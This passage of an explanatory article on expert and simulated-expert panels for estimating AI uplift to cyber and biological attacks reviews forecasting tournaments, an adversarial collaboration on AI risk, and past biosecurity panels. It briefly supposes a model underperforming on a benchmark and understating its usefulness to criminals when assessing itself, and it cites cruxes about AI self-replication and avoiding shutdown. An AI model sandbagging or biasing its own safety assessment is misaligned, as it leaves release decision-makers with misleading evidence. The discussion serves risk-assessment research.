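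Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. In the full sample, estimates of willingness ranged from close to 0% to more than 60% for every class of attacker. Some experts gave the state team of 100 a 1% to 5% chance of overcoming the main obstacle, and others gave it more than 50%. With only four experts, the median of 27% probably doesn't match any individual expert's estimate.

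The broad agreement that Halstead and Righetti report about the order of magnitude of the risk is a weaker finding than it may seem. Their own estimates, put through the same arithmetic, give about a 4% chance of an attack, so the highest and lowest of the three totals differ by a factor of nine. They had also moved some of their estimates of ability towards the survey's answers, which makes their agreement with the respondents less independent. They supplied the damage figures themselves, from $1 billion to $150 billion, because they considered damage a question of economics, not cybersecurity. This division of labour is sensible, but it means respondents could not disagree about the damage in this part of the survey.

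### Asking for the total

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The median expert estimate was 41% if AI removed the main obstacle, and the median superforecaster estimate was 15%. These were 3.5 and 3 times the groups' respective estimates for a scenario without further progress in AI. The two groups expected similar ratios, but the experts expected a much larger increase in percentage points.

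Direct questions also caused problems. GovAI's respondents gave answers about a $10 billion worm that were roughly in line with the historical record, but when asked for the total damage from all worms in 2026 without further progress in AI, the same people gave answers about ten times what the record suggests. Halstead and Righetti find the higher figures implausible and give them less weight. Small worms are unlikely to explain the gap, because the largest attacks should account for most of the damage. The form of the question seems to have affected these answers more than whether the respondent was an expert or a superforecaster.

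The survey also asked when AI would reach the assumed level of ability. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. Both forecasts came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was far better than earlier models at this kind of work. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. They don't think AI has met their definition yet, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards against cyber misuse was publicly available when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it. If it would, both groups' forecasts were years too late, as the forecasters' were for the virology test.

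### Language models as panel members

SaferAI's nine models needed thousands of estimates, far more than nine people had time to supply, so it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues could compare these simulated experts with the human ones.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies the factors, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. The close match on probabilities is less impressive because everyone had the same baselines, with limited room above them, so a cautious guess would often have been close to the human answer.

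Some of the simulated answers made little sense. For some factors, the language model predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, even though its instructions specified that this AI could do everything the weaker one could. In two of the nine scenarios, giving criminals or spies the best current AI seemed to reduce the total risk. The estimated risk fell partly because the language model replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which removed the high values that had been pulling up the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

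*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested the idea further with panels of five simulated experts, using GPT-5.1 for some panels and Claude Opus 4.1 for others. The first questions had known answers. Each panel saw the benchmark scores of all but one AI system and estimated the missing score. The estimates were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. The panels judged their own uncertainty less well, and their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

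In Cooke's terms, these are seed questions about AI alone. They are good evidence that language models can predict how an AI system will do on a test, but they don't measure whether the same models can predict how criminals behave, which much of the human experts' disagreement was about.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated both of SaferAI's studies. In the pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by nearly 17. A language model that agrees with "the experts" may agree with only one group of them. In the ransomware study, the panels differed widely on one quantity, the number of criminal groups. From a baseline of 10, the median estimate with the most capable AI was 27 for GPT-5.1, 30 for the humans and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1. Both language models had listed the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded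 criminal market, but they disagreed about how much these would limit the number. So simulated experts don't always give lower quantities than humans, although SaferAI's did.

Having one model play five experts also adds little variety. In the first round, two simulated experts run on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same simulated expert run on two different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the first difference fell to 0.5 and the second to 4.4. An organiser who wants a second opinion would therefore do better to use a second model than to add another simulated expert to the same one.

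Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes, whereas SaferAI says its process with human experts takes weeks or months. A simulated panel could help organisers find badly worded questions before experts spend time on them.

Using such a panel for the final answer creates a conflict of interest, because AI systems would be judging the danger of AI systems. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts, and its own Cybench score helped set the level that represented the best current AI. If a model scored below its ability on the test and also understated what criminals could do with its help, both errors would make the estimated risk too low. The errors wouldn't have to be deliberate. A model that is wrong about its usefulness to criminals will probably make the same mistake in all five roles.

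Neither study found that a model's estimates were biased in its own favour, but neither was designed to test for this. The very high estimate from Claude Opus 4.1 is some evidence against models generally understating the risk. Organisers could use models from several companies and conceal which system they were assessing. But when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the panels' estimates of test scores became little better than noise. A company that used its own model to decide whether that model was safe to release would still need people to check the answer.

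### When splitting the question does help people agree

The clearest case of a disagreement that went away was the ransom estimate. According to SaferAI's question sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000, but in each of Lorenz and Fritz's panels, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. After the researchers reworded the question, every simulated expert's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

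The lower figure is exactly 70% below the higher one, which matches the largest gap SaferAI had found between its simulated and human experts. The same misreading may explain part of SaferAI's gap, although SaferAI used a different model and nobody seems to have checked.

Feedback made this problem worse. One simulated expert on the Claude panel read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing that the others were much lower. The one GPT-5.1 expert with the correct reading kept its answer and suggested that the others were confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. Averaging the estimates would have hidden the mistake. The researchers could find it because the question was narrow and they could read the reasoning behind each number.

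Splitting the question exposed disagreement in all three of the human studies, but it clearly helped to remove only one disagreement, which was a misunderstanding. The differences over criminals' behaviour, states' willingness to attack and the meaning of a test score remained. None of the studies put the same question to similar panels with and without the split, so splitting might also have reduced disagreement in ways that they could not detect.

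They also split the question by stages of an attack or classes of attacker, and mostly asked every panellist about every part instead of giving each discipline the part it knows best. In the ransomware study, for example, the experts disagreed about whether AI would make victims more likely to pay. Some doubted that a system trained to program well would also negotiate well, which is a question for AI specialists. Others argued that company policy decides whether a victim pays, however persuasive the criminals are, which is a question for people who have dealt with ransomware attacks. SaferAI asked all nine experts for a single number that covered both questions.

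## Does discussion between the groups change minds?

Panellists in SaferAI's cybersecurity pilot had five minutes to discuss each problem. FRI has twice given people with opposing views far longer to persuade each other, four months in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023. Both projects were about whether AI and other dangers could kill much or all of humanity by 2100, which is a much broader question than uplift and much harder to check.

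### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) classed as experts on biological risk. The other experts included AI researchers and people who study existential risk in general. According to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone and gave their reasons, then later joined teams that discussed the forecasts and wrote up the best arguments for high, middling and low estimates.

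The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could not pay people for accuracy on its main questions about 2100, because nobody will know for decades who was right. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

The table shows the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

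| | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |

AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 8, or 2.6 percentage points. Biology experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens differed by a factor of 100, but by only 1 percentage point.

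Discussion did little to close these gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The gap on engineered pathogens grew, because the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk fell about tenfold between the first survey and the last while the biology experts' median rose slightly. For natural pathogens, both groups' estimates of extinction risk fell about tenfold, so the ratio between them stayed roughly the same.

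The biology figures are a poor test of persuasion, though. FRI kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the team discussions, in case the written arguments gave someone dangerous ideas. Only 7 of the 14 biology experts completed the last survey, so their median may have moved because of who left. Participants did discuss whether an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The biology experts' final forecast on that question was 10.25%, and the superforecasters' was 4%.

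An uplift panel would benefit from knowing what AI specialists thought about biology and what biologists thought about AI. The tournament is of limited help because it groups everyone from outside a subject together as "non-domain" experts. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their answers did not depend only on knowledge of one subject.

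### Who was right about the short-range questions?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about benchmark scores, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

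| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. This is one of the few comparisons that include AI specialists as a group, and they were more accurate. However, anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on all four questions, so the questions are almost a single test.

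On climate technology, the specialists' higher expectations made them less accurate than the superforecasters. The specialists predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only in the field where progress was fast.

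Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with people's views about existential risk, so weighting the participants by their short-range accuracy would probably have left the panel's estimate for 2100 about the same.

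### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had not properly heard the case for worrying about AI. Some participants also complained about the format. In comments on FRI's announcement, one said he waited more than a week for feedback, had forgotten the question by the time it arrived, and felt no connection with a team of "mostly anonymous usernames".

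FRI therefore organised an adversarial collaboration to find out why the two sides disagreed and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists with a good knowledge of AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

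The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small convergence was partly due to outside events. The project took place just after the release of GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected.

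### How much of the gap could a single fact close?

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour on each of four questions. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

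One pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how the calculation works. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. Their crux was whether independent evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, which would leave them about 30 points apart. If not, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would be about 19 points. Combining their forecasts gives the crux a 22% chance of happening, so the expected gap is

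0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about 1 point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which gives a reduction of 5.35%. They calculated the reduction for each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The table shows the median for some of the cruxes. A negative figure means learning the answer would be expected to widen the gap.

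| Would this happen by 2030? | Sceptics | Concerned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 5.35% |
| AI can assemble a complicated model car | 5% | 20% | 2.81% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 2.11% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 2% | 15% | 1.43% |
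| The US government requires testing before release | 10% | 80% | −0.03% |
| Countries enforce a six-month pause in AI development | 3% | 5% | −1.48% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | −10.33% |

The two groups were 70 points apart on whether the government would require testing, but settling that would not have brought them closer on the main question. An uplift panel could waste an afternoon on a disagreement like this. Its organisers could avoid that by asking members beforehand how much each disputed fact would change their final estimate.

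The figures are rough. Participants answered the question about evaluators twice, with slightly different wording, and the concerned group's median was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask what people would think if several of these events happened together, so the shares can't simply be added.

### Did they have different information?

Eight weeks of sharing information hardly brought the groups closer, which suggests that they didn't disagree because each knew things the other didn't. In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group did. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction.

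However, people can list an argument without understanding it, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Experience is also hard to pass on in a forum thread. The AI experts' better forecasts about benchmarks suggest that they knew something useful about the pace of progress, even if it wasn't enough to explain their views on extinction.

Missing information is probably a bigger part of the problem on an uplift panel than in a forecast of what AI will do in 2090, which nobody can check yet. A virologist who has never used the latest model can try it before the second round of estimates.

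### Did they start from different assumptions?

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann helps to explain how disagreement can survive a full exchange of views. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, rational people who know each other's current estimates, and know each other to be rational, can go on disagreeing only if they started with different probabilities.

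Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25%, and both see evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Multiplying each person's odds by five takes the sceptic to 0.5% and the concerned person to 62.5%. The gap grows from 25 points to 62, even though both treated the evidence the same way. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would take them to 0.02% and 6.25%, shrinking the gap to about 6 points. For the same reason, Blake and Yael would move closer mainly if the evaluators found nothing.

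Rosenberg and colleagues found signs in participants' writing that the two groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out others. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see demonstrations.

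Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected AI to be held back by robotics, slow adoption and a long tail of tasks that still need people. Biologists who doubt that a high test score will make much difference in a laboratory make a similar argument, though theirs is much easier to test. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

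It is difficult to show that starting assumptions caused the gap, because "worldview" can become a label for whatever the other explanations don't account for. Karger and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of anyone proving them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

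### Do worried people become the experts?

People who think AI might kill everyone are probably more likely to study AI risk than people who think the idea is silly. So a panel of experts on a danger could be more pessimistic about it than other well-informed people even if studying the danger changed nobody's mind.

Recruitment for the tournament made this more likely. FRI advertised for experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns that the biology experts are not a representative sample of their field. According to the full report, as quoted in a reader's comment on FRI's announcement, about 42% of experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. According to another comment, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, so the experts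 who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. The link between people's estimates for AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons also fits this explanation, since a generally worried person would give high estimates for all three.

But the biology experts weren't more pessimistic about everything, so general pessimism doesn't explain their forecasts well. They expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes by 2050 than the superforecasters did (0.5 against 0.68), and their median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people was zero. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific routes to disaster, or may have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

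Selection also doesn't show that the experts are wrong. People may have gone into the field because they noticed a real danger early. Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and over such short periods expecting little change is usually right. That habit may have made them less accurate on the AI benchmarks.

The adversarial collaboration can't settle the matter, because FRI chose the participants for their opinions. A better test would ask people for their estimates before they entered a field and again some years later. For an uplift panel, organisers can at least recruit some AI specialists and biologists who don't work on catastrophic risk, and check whether their estimates are lower than the other panellists'.

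### What does narrow a gap?

New results seem to change minds more than argument alone. Theory largely failed to persuade the sceptics, but their median estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators had found the dangerous abilities described above. After the laboratory trial in biology, FRI's respondents, who had also seen one another's forecasts, largely agreed on what a repeat would find. Their estimates of the risk of an outbreak barely changed, however. An experiment may lead people to agree on what it measured without reducing their disagreement about what follows from it.

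Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report more change in their beliefs than FRI observed. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said that the joint studies had shown when each side's theory held, which is useful even if nobody concedes. However, these results are self-reported, and the participants disagreed about questions that an experiment could address. A fair comparison would have panels discuss the same question, with some given a new result and others only more time to talk.

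Each side was also open to persuasion by its own peers. Of the cruxes due by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics would have been whether the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The most informative for the concerned group would have been whether respected AI safety researchers halved their estimates. Most sceptics said that a change of mind among those researchers would not affect their own views. On a mixed panel, a biologist who has changed her mind about AI may therefore persuade other biologists more easily than an AI specialist could.

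Reaching agreement does not by itself make forecasters more accurate. If the superforecasters and AI experts had compromised on the Mathematical Olympiad question, they would have agreed on a probability between 2.3% and 8.6% for something that happened. Taking the median of the tournament's forecasts required nobody to change their mind, and it improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual's forecasts.

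## Should a panel give one answer? Lessons from earlier panels on dual-use research

After eight weeks of argument in FRI's project on AI risk, one side's median estimate was 0.12% and the other's was 20%. Even when a panel remains this divided, its organisers must still answer whoever asked the question. A company has to release its model or hold it back, so it usually wants a single figure or recommendation. Critics object that a pooled figure hides which field dissented and why.

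Scientists and governments have faced this problem for decades with dual-use research, which produces knowledge or technology that people could use for good or harm. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) worries most about a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) defines this as work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment.

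The panels described here mixed biologists with doctors, lawyers, diplomats or security specialists. They show what happens to a disagreement when a panel reports its results, but they can't show whose judgment about AI to trust, because none had a group of AI specialists.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, two teams of virologists had each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them.

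The board's members included microbiologists, virologists, epidemiologists and lawyers, along with people who had worked in biodefence and law enforcement. Its acting chair, Paul Keim, was a geneticist who had helped investigate the anthrax letters of 2001.

In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members thought the discovery was important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. But they feared that someone would use the methods to make a dangerous virus on purpose. They also feared that publication would lead more laboratories to work on such viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely, as Butler and Ledford (2012) reported in *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*.

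The World Health Organization held a meeting about the research in February 2012, where the two teams explained their results further and participants discussed unpublished data. Both teams then revised their papers, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Members questioned the authors and heard from flu researchers, public health officials, journal editors and security experts. They also received a classified briefing.

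This time all 18 voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points. The government accepted the advice in April, and both papers came out by the end of June.

The board voted unanimously on Kawaoka's paper in December, then unanimously reversed its position less than four months later. The first vote's unanimity did not mean that the question was settled.

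### What did each side think the other had missed?

The most important disagreement about Fouchier's paper was over what his virus did. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority read the same revised paper and thought the modified viruses spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the original strain. Kawaoka's paper worried the minority less because he had used less virulent strains. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, his virus was a hybrid of H5N1 and H1N1 that killed none of the ferrets.

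Whether Fouchier had made such a virus was a question about virology. A security specialist might know who would want one, but would have to rely on virologists for the answer.

The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and pigs and choose strains for vaccines. The minority replied that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious flu virus before it spread. They added that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, in which case looking for the laboratory mutations could distract officials from more important ones.

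In the public debate, many flu researchers thought people concerned with security were underestimating the threat from nature. Kawaoka argued that H5N1 was already circulating and might evolve on its own to spread between mammals, so it would be irresponsible not to study how. Biosecurity specialists thought the virologists were too relaxed about others copying their methods and too hopeful about practical benefits.

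The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* later argued that many US assessments put too much emphasis on narrow technical details and too little on the social and scientific factors that affect whether terrorists could use a discovery. It also described intelligence analysts' contacts with science advisers as limited and ad hoc. If that is right, the analysts could easily have overestimated what terrorists could do with a published method.

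In its findings, the board gave the reasons on each side of the 12-to-6 vote but did not say which members or fields held them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the vote split virologists from security specialists, or whether the members who understood flu best were mostly in the majority.

### Which new information changed the votes?

The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) reproduces the official list of what the board considered in March. The list includes new and clarified information in the papers, the views of additional flu experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information. One clarification was that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it, although early news reports had suggested a deadly airborne virus.

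The government had also just issued a policy for overseeing this kind of research, and NSABB members worried that other countries would stop sharing flu data if the United States seemed to be withholding useful results. The December compromise had proved hard to carry out because nobody had set up a workable and legal way to give the missing details privately to people who needed them.

All of this reached the members at about the same time, so we can't tell from the vote which part changed their minds. They were also judging revised papers, so the question they answered in March was slightly different. An uplift panel would have the same difficulty if a company added safeguards to its model between two rounds of estimates. To find out which evidence changes the estimates, the organisers could ask for a new one after each piece of evidence.

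Whoever chooses the evidence also strongly influences the outcome. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to the NIH, the government agency that ran it, that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. He had lost the vote, so he was not neutral, but publishing the list of speakers and their fields would at least let outsiders judge such a complaint.

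### Asilomar and the missing disciplines

The NSABB's predecessors in the 1970s avoided much of this conflict by having scientists judge their own field. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

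Most participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA were molecular biologists, although a few lawyers spoke and journalists attended. After less than four days, nearly everyone supported a statement that most of the research could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. The NIH's new advisory committee on recombinant DNA, which also consisted mostly of scientists at first, turned the statement into detailed guidelines in 1976.

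This quick, practical result came partly from a narrow agenda. The organisers had left out biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes, which would have required other kinds of expert and probably caused more disagreement. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. In 1978 the government enlarged the NIH committee and brought in more people from outside research.

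Asilomar was also short of specialists in infectious disease, who knew more than molecular biologists about what it takes for a bacterium to cause an epidemic. When a group of these specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, they agreed that researchers could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic pathogen by inserting DNA. They thus saw less danger than many people at Asilomar had feared. Adding a neglected discipline to a panel won't necessarily raise the panel's estimate of risk.

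After residents objected to a planned laboratory at Harvard, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a review board of citizens who were not biologists. The board listened to both sides for months and in early 1977 recommended letting the work continue with a few extra safeguards, which was close to what the scientists had proposed. This agreement doesn't prove that either group was right, but it is more reassuring than agreement between two groups of molecular biologists would have been.

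### Two forecasts whose ten years are up

Unlike forecasts, the recommendations from the NSABB and Asilomar cannot be scored as right or wrong. Two other mixed panels gave probabilities for attacks within ten years, and both periods have now ended.

Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who had long worked on securing Soviet weapons, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts in late 2004 and early 2005. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) names the 85 who replied. They included former defence secretaries, a former CIA director, the physicist Joseph Rotblat and several journalists. Few were biologists, but 79 of the 85 estimated the ten-year risk of a major biological attack, even though they could skip questions.

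The second panel grew out of the argument over bird flu experiments. The US government had ordered an analysis of the risks and benefits of similar experiments, and *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that this required an idea of how likely a biological attack was. The 59 participants in its Delphi study came from biology, medicine, public health, national security and international affairs.

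| Event within ten years | Answers | Range | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in an attack (Lugar) | 79 | 0–100% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths (Lugar) | 79 | 0–100% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths (Lugar) | 80 | 0–100% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city (Lugar) | 82 | 0–100% | 39.8% | 40% |
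| Large-scale biological weapons attack affecting at least 100 people (Boddie and colleagues) | 59 | 1–100% | 57.5% | |

None of Lugar's four events had happened by 2024, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024). There was also no publicly known biological attack on at least 100 people in the ten years after the 2015 study.

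Lugar asked only about attacks by terrorists, so his question may not cover the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus, which killed hundreds of people and which Western governments blamed on the Syrian army. People can also mistake a biological attack for a natural outbreak. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon gave more than 700 people salmonella poisoning, and officials took about a year to learn that it was deliberate.

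### What can one quiet decade show?

It shows that the people who answered 100% were wrong. Four of Lugar's experts had said that a nuclear attack was certain within ten years, and three had said the same about a chemical attack. The evidence against the other answers is much weaker, because if the true chance of a nuclear attack was 29.2%, there was still a 71% chance that none would happen.

Taking all four of Lugar's questions together helps only a little. If the average answers were correct and the events were independent, the chance of a decade with none of them was

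0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 ≈ 20%

so a panel with perfect knowledge of the risks would have seen this result about one time in five. The true figure is probably higher, because the same things, such as good intelligence work, make all four attacks less likely. Four related questions from one decade are also far too few to measure calibration.

The average forecast in the 2015 study looks worse. It gave a 57.5% chance of an attack, and none happened, so it scores 0.33 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But the result only modestly favours a sceptic who had said 5%. The chance of a decade without an attack was 95% on the sceptic's view and 42.5% on the panel's, so that outcome was about 2.2 times as likely on the sceptic's view. A reader who thought the two views equally plausible in 2015 should now give the sceptic's view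 a probability of about 69%.

Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the rest, which was the right direction in this case. But as with the virologists' high forecasts for the laboratory trial, a single result can't show whether a group has better judgment or just tends to answer high or low.

Booker and colleagues judge Lugar's experts more harshly, calling their predictive ability poor. Part of their argument applies the experts' five-year answers to later five-year periods, but Lugar's five-year question covered only the five years after the survey. Their own example supports a milder conclusion. When they combined the survey answers with the absence of attacks, the average estimated probability of a nuclear attack within ten years fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

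The spread of the answers is better evidence of a problem, and it was already visible in 2005. Experts whose answers range from 0% to 100% can't all be well informed. Thirteen of the 79 answers on nuclear attack were between 50% and 59%, with only one in the 40s and one in the 60s, which suggests that many people chose 50%, perhaps because they had no idea. Booker and colleagues also estimated that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in the answers about attacks. Differences between the experts presumably explained some of the rest, but the researchers could not identify the causes because Lugar had published only group results.

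Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) recount in an appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that other researchers, who were writing about nuclear terrorism, asked Lugar's office for the anonymous answers in 2005. The office refused on privacy grounds, so nobody outside it could check whether diplomats were more worried than physicists. Booker and colleagues suggest labelling each person A, B, C and so on, which would let analysts follow one expert's answers across all the questions and compare professions without printing names. Members of small groups could still be identified. On a panel with one former CIA director, for example, a table row for "former intelligence chiefs" would reveal his answers.

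### What happens to a single number after publication

Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll, but most people who cited it left the warning out. Some also changed what the numbers meant. One paper, quoted by Baxter and colleagues, reported the 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world as the chance of one on the United States. A blog post reported the 30% to 40% chance of other attacks as a 30% to 40% increase in their likelihood. *Arms Control Today* gave the median for a nuclear attack, 20%, while several other publications gave the average.

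The estimates of the combined risk may have been the least reliable. Lugar wrote that the risk of any such attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He also wrote that the combined risk could not be calculated by simply compounding the separate risks, because they were not independent. Booker and colleagues could not work out where the two figures came from. Compounding the medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, close enough to suggest that Lugar's figures may have been calculated that way. One news headline then described the 70% as the chance of a nuclear terrorist act.

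A panel can't prevent careless quotation, but it can make some mistakes less likely by printing the spread of answers beside the figure. If Lugar had printed "20% (half of the experts were below this, and answers ran from 0% to 100%)", anyone copying the figure would have had to deliberately remove the words in parentheses.

### Four ways to report a split panel

A panel can agree on a text, publish a vote, pool its estimates or give separate results for each discipline. The five-person panel from the start of this article shows how much the choice matters. Three domain scientists put the probability of some outcome at 2%, 3% and 5%, and two AI specialists put it at 40% and 60%. Suppose a company will hold back its model if the probability is above 10%. The last column shows the results if a third AI specialist, who says 50%, replaces the scientist who said 3%.

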